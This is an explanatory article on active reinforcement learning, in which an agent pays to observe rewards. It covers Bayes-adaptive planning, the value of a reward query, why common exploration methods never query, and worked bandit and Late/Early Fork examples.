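# Bayes-Adaptive Planning for Reinforcement Learning with Paid Reward Queries

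## What is decided when an agent must pay to see its reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was, and it tries to make the total of its rewards as large as possible. In a variant called active reinforcement learning, the agent still earns a reward after every action but sees the number only if it pays a fixed amount. Paying to see a reward is a *query*, and the amount paid is the *query cost*, written c.

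Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, introduce the problem with a medical trial of two treatments. Giving a patient either treatment costs little, but a doctor must then judge whether it worked, and each evaluation costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the two treatments have almost the same average evaluation, and the decision is whether to continue the trial.

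Whether to pay for another evaluation depends on how many patients remain to be treated. Suppose the doctors are confident that the better treatment is worth at most £50 more per patient than the other. If 60 patients remain, knowing for certain which treatment is better would gain at most £3,000. That is less than the price of a single evaluation, so the doctors should stop paying and pick the treatment that looks better. If a million patients remain, the gain could be as much as £50 million, and many more evaluations may be worth buying. Standard learning methods don't make this calculation because, as Schulze and Evans point out, they base the choice to keep experimenting on the estimated difference between the options and ignore the price of measuring an outcome.

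### Where the problem came from

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) had posed the problem first, at a 2016 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, though the paper only went online in 2020. Owain Evans was an author of both papers. The paper starts from tasks that are very hard to score in advance, such as driving through a busy city or holding a conversation, where nobody can easily write a formula that rates every possible action. A person can instead judge the agent's actions as they happen, so nobody has to score situations that never come up. But that person's time costs money, so it makes sense to let the agent skip the question when it can already predict what the judge would say.

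Later work has the same motive but uses different examples. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) considers content moderation, where software must decide about short-lived messages immediately and only a human can reliably say afterwards whether the decision was right. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) adds the evaluation of generative AI, where checking a long legal argument or mathematical derivation can take an expert a lot of work. Data can also be easier to get than to evaluate in fields that don't rely on human feedback. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery, where software can generate billions of candidate molecules, but confirming that one works takes weeks in a laboratory and thousands of dollars.

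### States, policies and bandits

The standard model of an agent's situation is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which has a set of states and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. A reward function gives the reward for that action, or the probability of each possible reward if rewards are random. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of an online shop. The state is the type of customer and the contents of the cart, the action is the product the shop suggests next, and the reward is the profit at checkout. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of what happens next depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

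A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend only on the current state or on everything the agent has observed so far, and an agent that is still learning needs the second kind. The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, and the *horizon* is the number of steps it has to collect them. Because chance affects the outcome, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives as the goal of the whole field. Some authors also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below one, but Schulze and Evans use the simpler case of a plain sum over a known number of steps.

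A *multi-armed bandit* is an MDP with a single state. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), each with its own unknown odds. The gambler's actions don't change the machines, so the only decision is which arm to pull next. The medical trial is a bandit with two arms, one for each treatment. The arm with the best record so far may not be the best arm, and finding out requires pulling arms that look worse. This trade-off between exploration and exploitation exists even when the agent doesn't have to pay to see its rewards.

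### What the agent believes

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution over hypotheses. The distribution it starts with is the *prior*. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to one. The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next observation. The agent's *belief* is its current distribution.

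Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. The usual prior for p is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α+β). With α = β = 1, the density is flat and the agent expects an average reward of 1/2 from a pull. A reward of 1 has probability p, so after seeing one, the agent uses Bayes' rule to multiply the flat density by p, and the posterior is Beta(2, 1) with mean 2/3. After a reward of 0 instead, the posterior would be Beta(1, 2) with mean 1/3.

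In general, x successes in n observed pulls turn Beta(α, β) into Beta(α+x, β+n−x), so two running counts describe the whole belief about an arm. Starting from a flat prior, seven successes and three failures give Beta(8, 4). The mean is 2/3, the same as after a single success, but the distribution is much narrower, so one more result would barely move the mean. The prior matters most early on. Schulze and Evans gave their agents a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which puts more weight on arms that nearly always or nearly never succeed. Under that prior, a single success moves the mean from 1/2 to 3/4.

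If the agent pulls the arm without querying, it receives a blank symbol, the *null reward*, instead of a number. The agent decides whether to query before the reward arrives, so the null reward gives no information about whether the pull went well, and the two counts stay the same.

### The problem stated exactly

Schulze and Evans define an active reinforcement learning problem as an MDP together with a query cost c > 0. The agent knows the states, the actions, the horizon and c. It does not know the reward function and may not know the transition function either. At each time step t it picks a pair (iₜ, aₜ). Here aₜ is an ordinary action, and iₜ is 1 if the agent queries and 0 if it does not. The environment produces a reward rₜ and a next state, and the agent sees rₜ only if iₜ = 1. Its return is

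Return = Σₜ (rₜ − c × iₜ),

with the sum running over all time steps. Every reward counts, seen or unseen.

Take a two-armed bandit with four pulls and a query cost of c = 0.5. The agent pulls the left arm, queries the reward and sees a 1, then pulls the right arm, queries again and sees a 0. It then pulls the left arm twice without querying, and both pulls happen to give a reward of 1. The rewards add up to 3 and the two queries cost 1 in total, so the return is 2. The agent doesn't know its return because it didn't see the last two rewards.

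A reward counts toward the agent's return even if the agent does not observe it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of a small corridor with a positive reward in the rightmost cell and a button that turns on reward monitoring at a cost. The best policy is to walk to that cell and leave monitoring off, but an agent that does not yet know where the reward is has to press the button first.

On any single step, taking an action with a query returns exactly c less than taking the same action without one, so the agent can make up the difference only through better choices later. Schulze and Evans therefore treat a query as an ordinary move in a larger planning problem that tracks the agent's belief as well as its state.

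### When the price is very high or very low

If the query cost c is large compared with the returns on offer, the agent should never query and should act on its prior alone. If c is tiny, it can query every time and use any ordinary reinforcement learning method. Whether c counts as large or tiny depends on the horizon, as a rough calculation shows. An agent with flat priors on two coin-like arms expects 1/2 per pull from either. An agent that knew both probabilities would always pull the better arm and expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. Perfect knowledge of both arms is therefore worth only 1/6 per remaining pull. With two pulls left after the query, that comes to 1/3, so at c = 0.5 the agent should not query. With 3,000 pulls left, it comes to 500, and the agent must decide how many queries to buy.

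Krueger and colleagues describe another regime, in which c is far larger than the differences between the arms but the horizon is long enough for information to be worth buying. The reward lost by testing a poor arm is then small compared with c, so the agent's main problem is to end up with the best arm, which statisticians call best-arm identification.

Between the extremes, the agent must choose which actions to query and when to stop. In a bandit, the agent learns nothing from a pull without a query, so at the next pull it has the same belief and less time to benefit from a better one. A query that was not worth its cost c before is therefore still not worth it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the optimal strategy queries for some number of steps and then never again, and much of the later work on bandits, including their own "mind-changing cost" heuristic, is about finding that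 stopping point. In MDPs, stopping need not be final, because the agent can move to states it knows less about. It can also learn the transition function without querying, by observing where its actions lead, and sometimes it should do that before it queries any rewards.

Even a moderate price per query makes learning harder in the worst case. Suppose two arms differ by Δ in average reward and there are T pulls. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation of the worse arm loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. With paid queries, every observation of either arm costs c, so the total is about c/Δ². If the agent guesses instead, it loses TΔ when the guess is wrong. The worst Δ for the agent is the one at which learning and guessing lead to equal losses. The loss is then about T^(1/2) without a price and c^(1/3) × T^(2/3) with one. For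 a million pulls and c = 1, that is 1,000 against 10,000, ignoring constants. Tucker and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the second rate in the worst case. *The Cost of Information*, a 2026 paper on bandits in which the agent also sees some context before each choice, likewise finds that even small observation costs raise the worst-case rate.

Krueger and colleagues say explicitly that the agent's aim is to collect reward, not to learn the reward function for its own sake, and that knowing rewards more accurately helps only where it changes what the agent does. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so a query about the reward for being there would be wasted, however unsure the agent was about it.

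### What the problem leaves out

The formulation assumes that the agent sees the reward immediately after paying. The medical trial fits this assumption poorly, since patients can take months to recover, and Krueger and colleagues note that an agent acting much faster than its human judge could not get instant answers. Keeping someone on call to answer immediately is also expensive, whether or not the agent asks anything.

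The agent can query only the action that it is taking now, not an earlier or hypothetical one. Krueger and colleagues think this is natural when the judge can see details that the agent's state description omits, because the judge then has to see the actual situation. Otherwise it is a real restriction, and Chaudhari and colleagues drop it. They start with stored experience that has no rewards, and they can label a fixed number of states from anywhere in that data without having to reach them first. They found that the most useful labels were those that guided the agent along the best paths and those that helped it recover from mistakes. A good selection gave nearly optimal policies with far fewer labels than full supervision. But the number of labels is set in advance, whereas in active reinforcement learning the agent has to decide how much information is worth querying.

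The agent knows the price of a query, and that price is constant. A constant price is probably the least realistic of the assumptions, because a long proof takes much more work to check than a short factual answer. Schur and colleagues let the price depend on the action, and observe that the agent may then not need to query an expensive action if it can infer the value from similar, cheaper ones.

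Finally, paying always reveals the true reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study a more general model in which whether the agent can observe a reward can depend on the circumstances. For example, after a human supervisor goes home for the evening, the agent's actions still earn whatever reward the supervisor would have given, but no payment will reveal it. Some rewards may stay hidden permanently, and their agent is designed to assume the worst about them.

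## How does a query become a move in planning over beliefs?

To decide whether a query is worth its cost, a planner has to compare futures in which the agent knows different things. The states of an ordinary MDP describe the agent's surroundings but not what it knows, so two such futures can look identical. Bayes-adaptive planning distinguishes them by including the agent's belief in the state.

### Where the idea came from

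Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, studied control systems that improve with experience, including some in which the controller does not know the probabilities of its decisions' outcomes. For these systems, they proposed a state with two parts: the physical position of the system and an "information pattern", which is the controller's current probability distribution over the results of each decision. After each decision, the controller observes the system's new position and updates the distribution by a fixed rule.

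A probability distribution is awkward to store and compute with, so Bellman and Kalaba looked for cases in which a few numbers could describe it. In their example, a random disturbance equals 1 with unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. Given a prior, the numbers of ones and zeros seen so far determine the controller's belief about p. The state is then the position of the system and these two counts. The Beta counts for a bandit arm's reward work the same way.

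Martin's book *Bayesian decision problems and Markov chains* (1967) applied Bayesian methods to systems with unknown transition probabilities. Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002) sought the behavior that earns the most expected reward over an agent's whole time in an unfamiliar environment. The resulting planning problem is a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, or BAMDP. Each of its states is a pair (s, b) of a physical state s and a belief b, which Duff called a *hyperstate*. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, instead pair the physical state with the agent's full observation history, which is equivalent because the prior and the history together determine the belief.

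Most of this work assumes that the agent knows the reward function and has to learn the transitions. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that designers usually choose the rewards, whereas an environment's dynamics are often hard to model in advance. In active reinforcement learning, the rewards are always uncertain, so the belief has to cover them too.

### Building the BAMDP

Schulze and Evans turn active reinforcement learning into a BAMDP with two changes to the standard construction. They double the set of actions and add the null reward to what the agent can observe.

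Each physical action a becomes two actions in the BAMDP, (0, a) without a query and (1, a) with one. A two-armed bandit therefore has four actions. Both versions have the same effect on the physical world, and after either one the agent observes the next state s′. It also observes the reward r if it queried, and the null reward otherwise.

The agent then updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Let M be one complete hypothesis about the MDP, with its own transition and reward probabilities. After a query, the agent multiplies the probability of M by the chance of s′ under M and by the chance of r under M, then rescales. Without a query, every hypothesis gives the null reward a probability of 1, so the factor for r drops out and the agent updates only on s′.

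Suppose an agent opens a door that leads to room A or room B, and opening it earns a reward of 0 or 1. The agent starts with a count of one for each room and a count of one for each reward. It opens the door without querying and finds itself in room A. The room counts are now 2 and 1, so the agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to reaching room A the next time it opens the door. The reward counts are still 1 and 1. If the agent had queried and seen a reward of 1, the count for that reward would also have risen to 2.

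The BAMDP also needs its own reward function. The agent doesn't know the true reward, so the planner uses the average reward under the current belief and subtracts c if the agent queries. *VariBAD* (2019), a paper on learning Bayes-adaptive behavior with neural networks, likewise defines the reward of a hyperstate as an expectation under the posterior. The plan can therefore include the expected reward of an unqueried action, even though the agent will never find out the actual reward.

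The agent knows the BAMDP completely, even though it does not know the true MDP. From its current belief it can calculate the probability of each next state and each observed reward, and each observation leads to exactly one new belief. Guez and colleagues point out that the agent could therefore, in principle, solve the BAMDP before acting. The solution is the *Bayes-optimal policy*, which has the highest expected return under the agent's prior. On average, it can do no better than a policy designed with full knowledge of the true MDP, because the agent may have to spend time or money learning about the MDP.

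### The reward function as a hidden state

The same problem can also be written as a *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP, in which the agent does not see the full state and has to infer it from observations. A standard example is a robot that must work out its location from unreliable sensors. In active reinforcement learning, the hidden part of the state is the reward function, along with the transition function if that is also unknown, and this hidden part never changes. A query is a measurement that reveals something about the hidden part without changing the physical world.

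*Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that adding the unknown parameters to the state turns a BAMDP into a POMDP, and that any POMDP is in turn an MDP whose states are beliefs. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace this view to research on "dual control" in the early 1960s, in which engineers wanted a controller to represent its uncertainty about the system it was steering. Treating the problem as a POMDP makes planning methods designed for POMDPs available for paid queries.

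### The value of a query

Let Vₙ(s, b) be the highest expected return that the agent can get from hyperstate (s, b) with n steps left, and let V₀ be zero. Let μ(s, a, b) be the average reward for action a in state s under belief b. Write b[s′] for the belief after the agent has seen only the next state, and b[s′, r] for the belief after it has seen the reward as well. The two versions of action a then have these values:

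Without a query: Qₙ(s, b, 0, a) = μ(s, a, b) + E[Vₙ₋₁(s′, b[s′])]

With a query: Qₙ(s, b, 1, a) = μ(s, a, b) − c + E[Vₙ₋₁(s′, b[s′, r])]

E is an average, weighted by probabilities under b, over the possible next states and, if the agent queries, the possible rewards. Vₙ(s, b) is the largest of these values over all actions, with or without a query. Equations like these, which define a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it, are called Bellman equations.

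The average reward μ is the same in both lines and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

Qₙ(s, b, 1, a) − Qₙ(s, b, 0, a) = E[Vₙ₋₁(s′, b[s′, r])] − E[Vₙ₋₁(s′, b[s′])] − c

The difference between the two averages is the *value of the query*, the expected rise in future return from seeing this reward. If the agent is going to take action a, it should query exactly when this value exceeds the query cost c. If the two are equal, either choice is optimal. Krueger and colleagues state the same rule, but call the value of the query by its name in statistics, the "expected value of sample information".

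Future return here already includes the cost of any later queries. An agent that doesn't query now can still query later, so the rule compares querying now with the best plan that doesn't query now.

The option to query can change which action the agent should take. Suppose the left arm of a bandit has an average reward of 0.6 under the current belief and the right arm has 0.5. If the agent pulls the right arm without querying, it gives up 0.1 in expected reward and learns nothing. Pulling the right arm with a query is better than pulling the left arm without one only if the value of the query exceeds its cost c plus that 0.1. Krueger and colleagues therefore say that a bandit agent should pull an arm it believes to be worse only if it also queries.

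### Why the value of a query is never negative

Before the price is subtracted, seeing a reward cannot lower the agent's expected return. The agent can ignore the answer and follow the plan it would have followed without it, which earns the same return on average. Choosing the best plan after each answer earns at least as much on average.

The same argument has a geometric form. A fixed plan lists what the agent will do after every possible sequence of later observations. The plan has an expected return under each hypothesis M. Its expected return under a belief is the average of these returns, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, so it is a linear function of the belief. V is the maximum over all such plans, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The belief b[s′] is the average of the beliefs b[s′, r] that the agent might hold after seeing r, weighted by the probability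 of each r. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least as large as the value at the average, so the value of the query is at least zero. BEETLE, an approximate planner that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe, uses the same structure by storing the value of a BAMDP as a collection of linear functions of the belief.

Suppose an agent has two pulls left, one arm has a known average reward of 0.6, and the other has a flat prior. Without a query, the agent will use the last pull on the known arm and expect 0.6. If it instead pulls the unknown arm first and queries the reward, half the time it sees a 1, which raises that arm's mean to 2/3, and it pulls the same arm again. The other half, it sees a 0 and switches to the known arm. The last pull is now worth (2/3 + 0.6)/2, or about 0.633. The query adds about 0.033, so it is justified only if it costs less than that, even before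 counting the 0.1 the agent gives up by pulling the unknown arm first.

If the known arm gives a reward of 0.7 instead, the query has no value. After an answer of 1, the unknown arm has a mean of 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so the agent chooses the known arm whatever the answer. In general, a query has zero value exactly when a single plan is optimal after every possible answer.

That condition covers all later choices, including later queries. With many pulls left, the same first query can have a positive value, because two successes would raise the unknown arm's mean to 3/4 and make it the better arm. A planner that assumes it will never query again would miss this value. Krueger and colleagues warn that such a planner stops querying too early, since one more observation usually doesn't change which arm looks best.

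Schulze and Evans use two small MDPs to show how the value of a query depends on the choices the agent has yet to make. In Late Fork, the agent moves along a fixed path and chooses between actions only at the end. It cannot avoid the earlier rewards, so it should query only at the fork. In Early Fork, the agent chooses its path at the start, so the rewards all along both paths matter. The conclusion about Late Fork assumes that the rewards are independent under the agent's prior. If a reward on the fixed path were evidence about the rewards at the fork, querying it could be useful.

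Philosophers and decision theorists call the general result Good's theorem, after a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Under this theorem, someone who maximizes expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931 and adds that Frank Ramsey also reached the result in an unpublished note.

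The theorem holds only under certain conditions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the general claim false and examines what the proof assumes. One assumption is that looking does not change what the agent is betting on. The BAMDP satisfies this by construction, since a query has no effect on rewards or transitions and its price appears separately as c. A real evaluation might not satisfy it. For example, if patients in a trial take their medicine more reliably when they expect a doctor to examine them, querying changes the reward as well as revealing it. The proof also assumes that the agent will make the best use of the answer, which an approximate planner may fail to do.

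### Why planning in one fixed model never leads to a query

Many successful exploration methods avoid the difficulty of planning over beliefs. They choose one MDP, plan as if it were the true one, act for a while and then update. This fails with paid queries because, if the planner holds the belief fixed, the future value is the same whether or not the agent sees the reward. The query then has zero value, and taking any action with a query is worse than taking it without one by exactly c. Schulze and Evans make the same point about a known MDP, where an optimal agent never queries.

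*Optimism in the face of uncertainty* is one such method. The agent adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it knows little about, then plans with the inflated estimates. This works well in ordinary reinforcement learning because either the action is as good as hoped, or the agent sees a disappointing reward and lowers its estimate. With paid queries, the agent can take a disappointing action without seeing the reward, so it may not lower its estimate.

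*Beyond Optimism* gives an example of this in a corridor with a monitoring button. A small coin is at the left end, close to where the agent starts, and a large coin is at the far right. The agent begins with the same high estimate for both. It walks to the small coin because it is closer, and doesn't press the button because pressing it carries a penalty. It therefore never sees what the small coin is worth, so its estimate stays high and it keeps going back.

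*Thompson sampling* draws one MDP at random from the current belief and follows the best policy for it. In ordinary bandits, the random draws make the agent try different arms, and the rewards it sees gradually concentrate its belief on the true MDP. With paid queries, the best policy for every MDP it could draw is never to query. The agent still switches between arms, but it learns nothing from them and keeps drawing from the same prior.

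A planner can also use the average of all the MDPs it considers possible. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, describe this *mean MDP* as a simple alternative to full Bayesian planning, since it fixes the belief while the agent plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can solve the mean MDP again after each new observation. With paid queries, the reward part of the belief never changes, so the agent keeps acting on its prior average.

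All three methods therefore earn an average reward of only 1/2 per pull, the prior average, on a two-armed bandit with flat priors, even when thousands of pulls remain and a few queries at 0.5 each would clearly gain more reward than they cost.

Optimism can still lead an agent to query if the agent is also unsure what querying does. Kazemipour and colleagues build on an optimistic algorithm whose bonus for an action shrinks as the agent takes it more often. In their setting, the agent may not know what monitoring costs or how it affects later states, so each combination of a physical action and a monitoring action has its own bonus. When the agent acts without monitoring, the bonus for that combination shrinks while the bonus for the monitored version stays high, so the agent eventually tries the monitored version and sees a reward. In active reinforcement learning, though, the agent already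 knows that a query costs c and changes nothing else. The only bonus left is for the unknown reward, and it is the same with or without a query, so it gives the agent no reason to query.

Kazemipour and colleagues supplement this effect with a second, optimistic planner, which runs alongside the main one to make sure the agent observes every reward it can. Without it, the agent's pessimism about unseen rewards could keep it from ever observing them.

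Another way to get an agent to query is to reward it for learning. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) adds a bonus for *information gain*, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty. If the bonus were for information about rewards, only the query version of an action would earn it, so the agent would have a reason to pay for queries. But the bonus would also favor queries about uncertain rewards that cannot affect any decision, such as those on the fixed path in Late Fork. It would also need a scaling factor to convert information into units of reward, and the decision to query would depend on that factor. The BAMDP needs no such conversion because the value of a query is already an amount of future reward.

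### Why a temporal-difference learner avoids queries

*Temporal-difference learning* fails for a different reason, since it doesn't plan with a model. The best-known version, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, the learner moves the entry for the action it took toward the reward it received plus the highest entry for the next state. With paid queries, the table has separate entries for (0, a) and (1, a).

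The entry for (1, a) moves toward r − c plus the best value at the next state. For (0, a) the learner does not observe r, so suppose it uses its estimate from earlier queries instead. Both versions of the action lead to the same next states, and the table has only one set of entries for each of those states, so the two entries settle at values that differ by c. Schulze and Evans conclude that the learner learns to avoid querying any action, even those it needs to query many times.

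Query answers help this learner by making its table more accurate and its later choices better. But the improvement raises the value of the next state equally for both versions of the action, so the learner gives the query no credit for it.

If a programmer counts the null reward as zero, the learner will behave as though it never earned the rewards it didn't see. For an arm with an average reward of 0.8 and a query cost of 0.5, a pull with a query then appears to be worth 0.3, and a pull without one appears to be worth nothing. The learner would keep querying on every pull, long after it had nothing left to learn.

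Q-learning usually includes some random exploration, so the learner will make a few queries by accident. Suppose it picks one of the four actions of a two-armed bandit at random on 10% of its pulls. Half of those random choices are queries, or about 50 in 1,000 pulls. They provide some information, but they are spread evenly, so a query is as likely on the last pull, when its answer is useless, as on the first. Giving the table a separate entry for each hyperstate would let the learner credit a query for the knowledge it brings. But the learner would then be trying to solve the BAMDP, and Duff found that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

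## What does the exact plan look like, and why is it out of reach beyond tiny problems?

The number of hyperstates grows so fast that a planner can rarely consider them all, but a bandit with one unknown arm is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with unknown probability p and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior for p. Each query costs c = 0.5, and the agent has T pulls.

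Under the prior, both arms have an average reward of 1/2, so an agent that never queries expects a total reward of T/2 whichever arms it pulls. An agent that knew p would always pull the better arm and expect 5/8 per pull, the average of max(p, 1/2). Queries can therefore add at most 1/8 per pull.

### Solving a small bandit by hand

The agent would learn nothing from querying the known arm, so it only queries the unknown one. The tree below shows how the agent's belief can change. Each branch is a reward that the agent might see after a query.

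```
Beta(1,1), mean 1/2
|-- sees 1 (prob. 1/2): Beta(2,1), mean 2/3
|     |-- sees 1 (prob. 2/3): Beta(3,1), mean 3/4
|     |-- sees 0 (prob. 1/3): Beta(2,2), mean 1/2
|           |-- sees 1 (prob. 1/2): Beta(3,2), mean 3/5
|           |-- sees 0 (prob. 1/2): Beta(2,3), mean 2/5
|-- sees 0 (prob. 1/2): Beta(1,2), mean 1/3
```

The simplest plan with a query is to query once and then commit to one arm. The first pull still earns 1/2 on average, but the query costs c. If the agent sees a 1, it stays with the unknown arm and expects 2/3 per pull. If it sees a 0, it switches to the known arm and gets 1/2. The average of the two is 7/12, which is 1/12 more per pull than without the query. This improvement applies to the remaining T − 1 pulls, so the plan's net gain is (T − 1)/12 − c. At c = 0.5, the plan breaks even at T = 7 and comes out ahead for any longer horizon. With 40 pulls, it raises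 the expected return from 20 to 22.75.

When T is 7 or less, no plan with several queries is worth its price. This follows from a result in *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), which studies an agent that can buy evidence at a fixed price before making one final choice. The paper proves that if one more query isn't worth its price now or in any state the agent can still reach, then no plan with more queries is worth its price either.

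A single query is worth most when the two arms look equally good. In that case, a query made after n observations of the unknown arm adds 1/(4(n + 3)) to the expected reward of each later pull, which is 1/12 at the start, 1/20 after two observations and 1/28 after four. T − n − 1 pulls remain after the query, so the total gain from a single query cannot exceed c = 0.5 once n reaches (T − 7)/3. For T = 7, this rules out even the first query, so the threshold of 7 holds for every possible plan. For T = 50, it rules out a sixteenth query, though the best plan stops much earlier.

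Suppose the agent has queried once and seen a 1, so the unknown arm now has a mean of 2/3. If the agent queries again and sees another 1, the mean rises to 3/4. If it sees a 0, the mean falls to 1/2, which only ties with the known arm. Neither result would make switching to the known arm better than staying, so one further query has zero value, however many pulls remain.

A plan of up to two more queries can still be worthwhile. The agent queries once, then queries again only if it sees a 0. Two zeros have probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and bring the mean down to 2/5. The agent then switches to the known arm and gains 1/10 on each remaining pull. With m pulls left before the plan starts, the expected gain is (m − 2)/60. The agent always makes the first query and makes the second a third of the time, so the expected cost is 4c/3, or 2/3. The expected gain exceeds this cost when m is greater than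 42. Working backwards through the tree shows that plans with more queries don't lower this threshold.

After a 0 on the first query, the agent needs an even longer horizon to justify querying again. The unknown arm's posterior mean is now 1/3, so pulling it gives up 1/6 of expected reward on top of the query cost. The agent would need to see a 1, which ties the arms, and then another 1 before the unknown arm looked better. The same kind of calculation shows that a second query is worthwhile only when more than 52 pulls remain.

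These thresholds give the complete optimal plan for T = 50. The agent first queries the unknown arm. If it sees a 0, it takes the known arm for the other 49 pulls. If it sees a 1, it queries again, because the 49 pulls left exceed the threshold of 42. If the second query also shows a 1, the agent stops querying and stays with the unknown arm. If it shows a 0, the agent makes a third and last query and uses the result to choose between the arms. The expected return is about 28.64, compared with about 28.58 for the one-query plan, so the extra planning adds very little here.

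The two later queries are valuable only when bought together. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* studies this effect in the problem of choosing the best of several alternatives after a limited number of measurements. It finds that each extra measurement is worth less than the last only once each alternative has been measured enough times. Before that, a second measurement can be worth more than the first. As a result, when many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some of them than to spread the measurements evenly.

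### Why a bandit agent queries first and then stops

In the plan for T = 50, every pull with a query comes before every pull without one. Krueger and colleagues describe this query-then-stop pattern, and an exchange argument proves that every bandit with a constant query cost has an optimal plan of this form.

Moving an unqueried pull to the end of a plan never lowers the plan's expected return. Suppose one plan starts by pulling some arm a without a query and then follows a plan P for the remaining pulls, while a second plan starts P immediately and saves the spare pull for the end. The agent learns nothing from the unqueried pull, so P starts from the same belief in both cases and earns the same expected return. In the second plan, the agent can use the spare pull on whichever arm looks best at the end. On average, this earns at least as much as pulling a at the start, because a is still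 an option and the agent may have learned of a better one. Repeating the exchange moves every unqueried pull after every query.

The argument holds only if the arms stay the same over time and the price does not fall. If queries were going to be cheaper tomorrow, waiting could make sense.

A known horizon also guarantees that the queries end. Hay and colleagues describe an agent with no horizon that compares an arm with a known success rate of 1/2 to another whose rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Its belief depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. If evidence is worth paying for when successes and failures are tied, it is worth paying for at every later tie, no matter how much the agent has already spent. They show that long runs of this kind become exponentially unlikely, but the agent never reaches a fixed number of observations at which it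 must stop. With a horizon of T pulls, each later tie leaves fewer pulls in which to use the answer, and eventually the query is no longer worth its cost.

### Early Fork and Late Fork

In an MDP, the agent may have good reason to query, stop, and later query again. In Late Fork and Early Fork, the two small MDPs from Schulze and Evans, the agent goes through the same environment repeatedly, and each pass from the start is an *episode*. Taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. In the basic version, the agent knows where actions lead but not what rewards they give.

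Late Fork is a line of states numbered 0 to N, and the agent chooses between two actions only at state N. In Early Fork, the agent's only choice is at state 0.

In Late Fork with N = 2, the agent collects a reward u, then a reward v, and then chooses between rewards x and y. Its return for the episode is u + v + x or u + v + y. The difference is x − y, which doesn't depend on u or v. Schulze and Evans call actions like the first two *unavoidable*, and when rewards are independent, the agent never needs to query them.

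Each episode therefore has two steps without a query and a third where the agent may query. Over several episodes, the optimal agent alternates between not querying and querying, and BAMCP++, a tree-search planner, showed the same pattern in tests. The exchange argument for bandits fails here because the agent can't postpone the first two steps, which it must take to reach the fork.

In Early Fork, every reward after the choice depends on which branch the agent takes. If each branch has three rewards, the agent is comparing x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with y₁ + y₂ + y₃, and any of the six rewards can change which total is larger. With flat priors on rewards of 0 or 1, one query moves a branch's estimated total up or down by 1/6, the same shift as in the worked bandit, however long the branch is. But the true totals can differ by as much as 3, and the agent can discover a difference that large only by querying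 at several places along the branches.

A small example shows how much the agent can gain by learning the transitions, which is free, before it makes its first query. Suppose each episode starts in front of two doors. Each door leads to a room where the agent takes an action that earns 0 or 1, with a flat prior on the probability of earning 1 in each room. There is a 1/2 chance that both doors lead to the same room, in which case the agent can't avoid that room and a query there is useless. An agent that plans to query once over T episodes could do so in the first episode. The query's answer is worth 1/12 per later episode if the rooms differ and nothing if they are the same, so the expected gain is (T − 1)/24 − c.

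Alternatively, the agent can go through the left door without querying and take the right door in the next episode. It sees which room it is in before it acts there, and it queries only if the room is new. The expected gain is (T − 2)/24 − c/2. The agent loses one episode's benefit, worth 1/24 on average, but avoids a wasted query half the time. Waiting is better whenever c is above 1/12, and at c = 0.5 it is better by about 0.21.

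### Counting the beliefs

The standard way to compute an optimal plan is *dynamic programming*, which starts from the last step and works backwards, finding the best action in every hyperstate. How much computation this takes depends mainly on the number of hyperstates.

With K coin-like arms, the agent's belief consists of 2K counts, the successes and failures it has seen on each arm. According to Krueger and colleagues, for a fixed K, the number of possible beliefs over n pulls grows no faster than n^(2K), up to a constant factor. Murphy gives the same bound for ordinary bandits.

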